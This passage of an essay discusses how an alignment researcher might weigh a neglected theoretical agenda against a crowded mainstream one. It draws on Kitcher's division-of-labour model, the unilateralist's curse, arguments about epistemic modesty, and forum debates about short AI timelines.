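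Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. The range of methods their agents tried did not correlate with how well the agents did, and starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help. But Chen and colleagues gave each run a single human idea, which tests whether people choose better starting points than agents do, while Wen and colleagues gave a team nine different starting points at once. Chen and colleagues' agents also kept a fairly steady range of methods without help, perhaps because they all began with a broad survey of the literature. Assigning them different directions may therefore have had little bunching to prevent.

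In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents pursued the directions they were assigned without having to be persuaded that those directions were the best. Agents are also cheap, at about $4 an hour by Chen and colleagues' estimate, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Where a problem has a reliable score, the field can therefore afford to keep testing approaches that most of its members doubt, and conciliation among those members should do little harm. Theory and other work without such a score still depend on people. Wen and colleagues hope that handing the measurable problems to agents will give those people more time for "vaguer, riskier bets".

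## Should an alignment researcher take up a contrarian agenda?

Tess, an imaginary alignment researcher, has to choose between two agendas. Nine of her colleagues work on the leading one, which involves training existing AI models and testing how they behave. Nobody in her group works on the other, a mathematical theory of how AI agents make decisions. This second agenda is contrarian, meaning that most of the field thinks it is less promising than the leading ones, and Tess agrees. It belongs to agent foundations, the most theoretical part of AI safety. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of the field's papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025.

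### Agreeing with colleagues and leaving them

Suppose the numbers from the vaccine example apply here, with full prospects of 0.5 for the leading agenda and 0.3 for the theory, and k at 0.2. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real agendas. In Kitcher's model, Tess would add about 0.015 to the chance of success as the tenth person on the leading agenda and about 0.054 as the first person on the theory. She can accept her colleagues' ranking of the two agendas and still add more than three times as much to the chance of success by working on the one they rank lower.

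Even if her colleagues persuaded her that the theory's full prospects were 0.1 instead of 0.3, she would add 0.018 by working on it, still slightly more than 0.015. They would have to bring her estimate below about 0.08 to change her decision.

Tess doesn't need to be unusually selfless to choose this way. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a LessWrong post about Kitcher's paper, argues that a truth-seeker has good reason to look where few others have, because more is left to discover there.

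### How the choice can reverse

The result depends on several things Tess may not know. The table shows how much she would add to the chance of success under different assumptions, all of them invented.

| Case | Added on the leading agenda | Added on the empty one | Where Tess does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine colleagues on the leading agenda, k = 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.054 | The empty one |
| The same, with a short deadline (k = 0.05) | 0.0155 | 0.0146 | The leading one, barely |
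| A short deadline and 599 colleagues on the leading agenda | Almost 0 | 0.0146 | The empty one |
| Each agenda needs 20 people to reach its full prospects | 0.037 | 0.002 | The leading one |
| k = 0.2, and a 0.05 chance of doing harm on the empty agenda | 0.015 | 0.004 | The leading one |

Kitcher's model has no deadlines, because he assumes the two methods' chances stay in the same ratio over any period of time. A simple way to add one is to lower k, since each person gets less done before time runs out. At k = 0.05, as in the vaccine example, all ten people should work on the leading agenda. But 600 people should split almost evenly, with about 305 on the leading agenda and 295 on the other, because 600 are enough to bring both close to their maximum chance of success. A short deadline is therefore a reason for a small group to concentrate on one agenda, but not necessarily for a whole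 field.

A deadline may also slow one agenda more than the other. Theory often takes years to become useful, while an experiment on an existing model can take an afternoon. If k is still 0.2 for the leading agenda, Tess should join that agenda if the theory responds to her work less than about a quarter as fast as the leading agenda does.

The harm row assumes a 0.05 chance that the contrarian agenda causes a setback as large as the gain from success. Any chance above about 0.04 reverses the original choice. If the leading agenda can also do harm, only the difference between the two risks matters.

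### If AI will soon do the research

Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an agenda can be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it. Many people in AI safety have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to take over most research within a few years. This seems to count heavily against slow theoretical work, but the AIs will need directions, and people can direct them better on a line of research that someone has already partly worked out.

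The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed in a reply that a half-finished theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from policy and from safety work on existing systems. A flawed theory might also mislead the AI systems that inherit it. Dividing Tess's 0.054 by ten gives about 0.005, so she should stay with her colleagues. If the factor were three, she should still leave. Nobody has measured this factor, and Charbel-Raphaël points out that theorists have a motive to believe whatever makes their work look relevant.

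Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, doubted that AI systems would take up an agenda that the leaders of AI companies don't respect. On his view, Tess should spend much of her time making the theory credible and explaining how it would help. John Wentworth replied that researchers outside the companies can use publicly available models to work on their own agendas. That is a good answer as long as such models remain available and the project needs little computing power. Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep more of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it, which would leave outsiders far behind.

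Automation may strengthen the case for theory. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, considers experiments the most obvious fit for current AI abilities. He groups designing tests and measurements with conceptual work, and says it is often the hardest part of empirical research. If he is right, AI agents will crowd the leading agenda first, and a human who joins it will add even less.

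*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Setting aside how likely each date is, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately could reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 case, but it advises funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. By this reasoning, theory suits a newcomer or a patient funder better than it suits someone who could soon make existing models safer.

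This advice assumes something can be done in the short term. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* points out that a researcher who thinks no approach can help soon has no reason to prefer quick projects, even if she thinks the danger is close.

### Fit, money and advice

Tess's own abilities may matter more than the average prospects of the agendas. Theory's advantage grows if she is a gifted mathematician and a mediocre engineer, and disappears if she is less than about a quarter as productive at theory as the person the numbers apply to.

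People also tend to work better on ideas they find convincing. A commenter called xccf makes this point in response to Michael Aird's forum post *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021), and adds that people understand their own reasons better than borrowed ones. Someone who adopts a colleague's agenda may later find that she misunderstood what the colleague thought was important about it. Aird agrees, but thinks that differences in skill can outweigh this. If Alice thinks X matters most and Bob thinks Y does, but each is better suited to the other's topic and respects the other's judgment, they may both do best by swapping. Tess might likewise find a colleague who believes in the theory more than she does but is needed on the experiments.

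Working outside the mainstream has practical drawbacks too, including the lack of feedback that Shimi described. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and funding favor unambitious research, and thanks people who took risks on ambitious directions that failed. These obstacles explain why a promising agenda might have nobody working on it, and so why the next person could do a lot of good there, but they also make that person less productive. Before choosing the theory, Tess should find a funder and at least one person who can tell her when a proof is wrong.

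Buck Shlegeris, replying to Braun, was less willing to praise ambition in general. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work, but thought that research on the inner workings of models had probably been bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. That research was ambitious but not neglected, since hundreds of people worked on it. In the calculation for Tess, an agenda is worth more when few others work on it, whether or not it is bold.

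An alignment researcher may give up very little by leaving the leading agenda if someone else would take her place. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, says that leading AI companies can easily find equally talented engineers for any job that a worried researcher turns down. He concludes that worried researchers should still take these jobs, because their replacements wouldn't care about existential risk and would have less interest in methods that could work on superintelligent AI. His argument therefore favors a company job if she would use it to change what the company works on, but the theory if she would do the same experiments as her replacement.

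### Work that could make things worse

Some alignment research could also help people build more powerful AI. Its defenders usually say that it helps alignment more. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* replies that most of the supposed benefits to alignment haven't happened yet, so a motivated person can conclude whatever she likes.

Mainstream alignment work may carry this risk too. Halberstadt describes a dispute about whether it does more harm than good. Critics say that its methods are unlikely to work on superintelligent AI and that they help companies release products sooner. Defenders say that researchers are learning things that may help later, and that safer models can speed up alignment research. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* also argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI while it has safety problems they can see and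 understand. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward, while problems that leaders don't understand may remain. If that is right, the risk of harm could favor Tess's theory over the leading agenda.

Tess should be careful about relying on her own estimate of such risks. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

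Suppose each of N people acts if she thinks the action would do more good than harm. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then p, the chance that any one person overestimates the value enough to act, is about 0.16. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person's estimate is usually further from the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

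One remedy is for each person to ask what she would believe if she knew everyone else had decided against acting, since that is when her choice makes the difference. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, a person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. A simpler remedy is to let the group vote, or to imagine how it would vote, and go along with the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Tess does the reverse when she chooses the theory, because she shares her colleagues' opinion but acts differently.

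These two policies are compatible because they suit different actions. Tess can choose her agenda by herself. If the theory fails, she has mainly lost her own time, and nine people are still working on the leading agenda. If it succeeds, everyone benefits. A field can therefore let its most optimistic members try unpopular ideas. But Tess shouldn't decide by herself to publish a result that makes AI much more dangerous, since one person's mistake would harm everyone and nobody could take the result back.

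She should also ask people outside her agenda. As Bostrom and colleagues note, a vote among those able to take an action leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. Similarly, researchers who thought the theory dangerous would not have joined the agenda, so those who did will tend to underestimate the danger.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this side. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some recklessness helped. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse doesn't affect everyone equally, because people who know how fallible they are already act more cautiously. This is less reassuring than it sounds,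 because one incautious person is enough to cause the harm.

### Keeping two opinions

To use her colleagues' opinions well, Tess needs to know which of them reached those opinions independently. Members of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where many AI safety researchers write, address this by distinguishing independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression, much like Barnett's inclination, can draw on other people's arguments but not on the fact that they agree or disagree. An all-things-considered belief takes their opinions into account as well. Aird recommends keeping track of both and saying which one you are reporting, as Ruth could do with her 0.7 and 0.34.

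The idea is older than Aird's post. *Independent impression*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, dates its wider use to around 2017, when Gregory Lewis independently drew the same distinction in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Lewis defends the Equal Weight View for almost every question. He sees that a community would stagnate if everyone merely deferred, so he wants people to keep developing unpopular views while admitting that these are probably wrong. He also suspects that many people couldn't spend years on an idea they expected to fail.

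A commenter on Lewis's post describes a simulation that shows the danger of reporting only opinions already adjusted toward other people's. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a weighted average of her own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more weight people give to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the truth. If the first person relies on her observation alone and everyone after her gives the crowd 90 percent of the weight, her guess still makes up about 66 percent of the crowd's average after 100 people, compared with 1 percent if nobody deferred. This is a strong argument against announcing deferential guesses, but not against holding them, because if everyone announced her own observation, each person could still believe the average.

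Keeping the two opinions apart may be difficult. Emrik, a commenter on Aird's post, thinks they influence each other over time, and suggests that people who contribute mainly by sharing opinions should partly ignore what others believe. This would make their opinions more useful to the community but less useful for their own decisions.

Other critics attack modesty itself, arguing that because many philosophers reject it, a modest person should apparently doubt it too. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) imagines a student who is modest about everything. Members of a philosophy club, who seem to know more than she does, tell her that rational people ignore their own fallibility. Because she is modest, she becomes inclined to agree, but she stays modest anyway. Christensen argues that this can be rational, even though the student thinks it probably isn't. If he is right, Tess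 can keep taking her peers seriously even though many of them think she shouldn't.

Tess can't choose what to work on from either of her two opinions alone. Aird bases his research and career decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs. Xccf worries that if everyone did so, too many people would prepare for the most likely scenario, and prefers that people follow their independent impressions, so that the community's work reflects the whole range of opinion. But Tess and all her colleagues rank the leading agenda first either way, so if they each worked on whatever seemed most promising, all ten would choose it. She also has to count how many people are working on each agenda. Xccf comes close to this in a later comment, saying that people need to see how the community is currently using its resources.

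### When to stop

Tess chose the theory for reasons that can change, so she can decide in advance which changes would make her leave. If nine people are still on the leading agenda, she should stay if six others have joined her on the theory, but she would do more good by going back if seven have. She should also leave if the deadline moves too close for the theory to be useful in time, or if the extra risk of harm rises above about 0.04.

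Lack of progress is harder to judge, because a theorist can always say that the important result is coming soon. Suppose Tess thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the theory is sound. She expects a sound theory to produce a result that outside experts find useful in 60 percent of years, and an unsound one to do so in 20 percent. A year without such a result is half as likely if the theory is sound (0.4 against 0.8), so it halves the odds that the theory is sound. Her credence falls to 0.18 after one such year, 0.10 after two and 0.05 after three. The theory was worth pursuing only while her credence was above about 0.08, so she should stop after the third year. These numbers are also invented, but writing down her own before she starts would make it harder to excuse failure later. Somebody outside the agenda should decide whether a result counts as useful.

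If she already allowed for her colleagues' doubts when she arrived at 0.3, they give her no new reason to stop. A new objection would, and so would evidence against an assumption that the agenda depends on. Steven Byrnes, for example, works on the safety of AI that would learn as the human brain does. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), his latest public review of his own work, he writes that he thinks the brain's main learning algorithm is different from today's language models and more powerful. Strong evidence that language models can do everything the brain's algorithm can would weaken his case for the agenda, even if the research itself were going well.

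The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for a similar reason. Bostrom et al. describe how he kept quiet in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb, then told colleagues after war broke out because he thought Germany was probably building one. By the time he left, he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

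If Tess stops, she should write up what she tried and why it failed, unless the details are dangerous. Another researcher, or an AI system, could then start from her results instead of repeating her three years of work.
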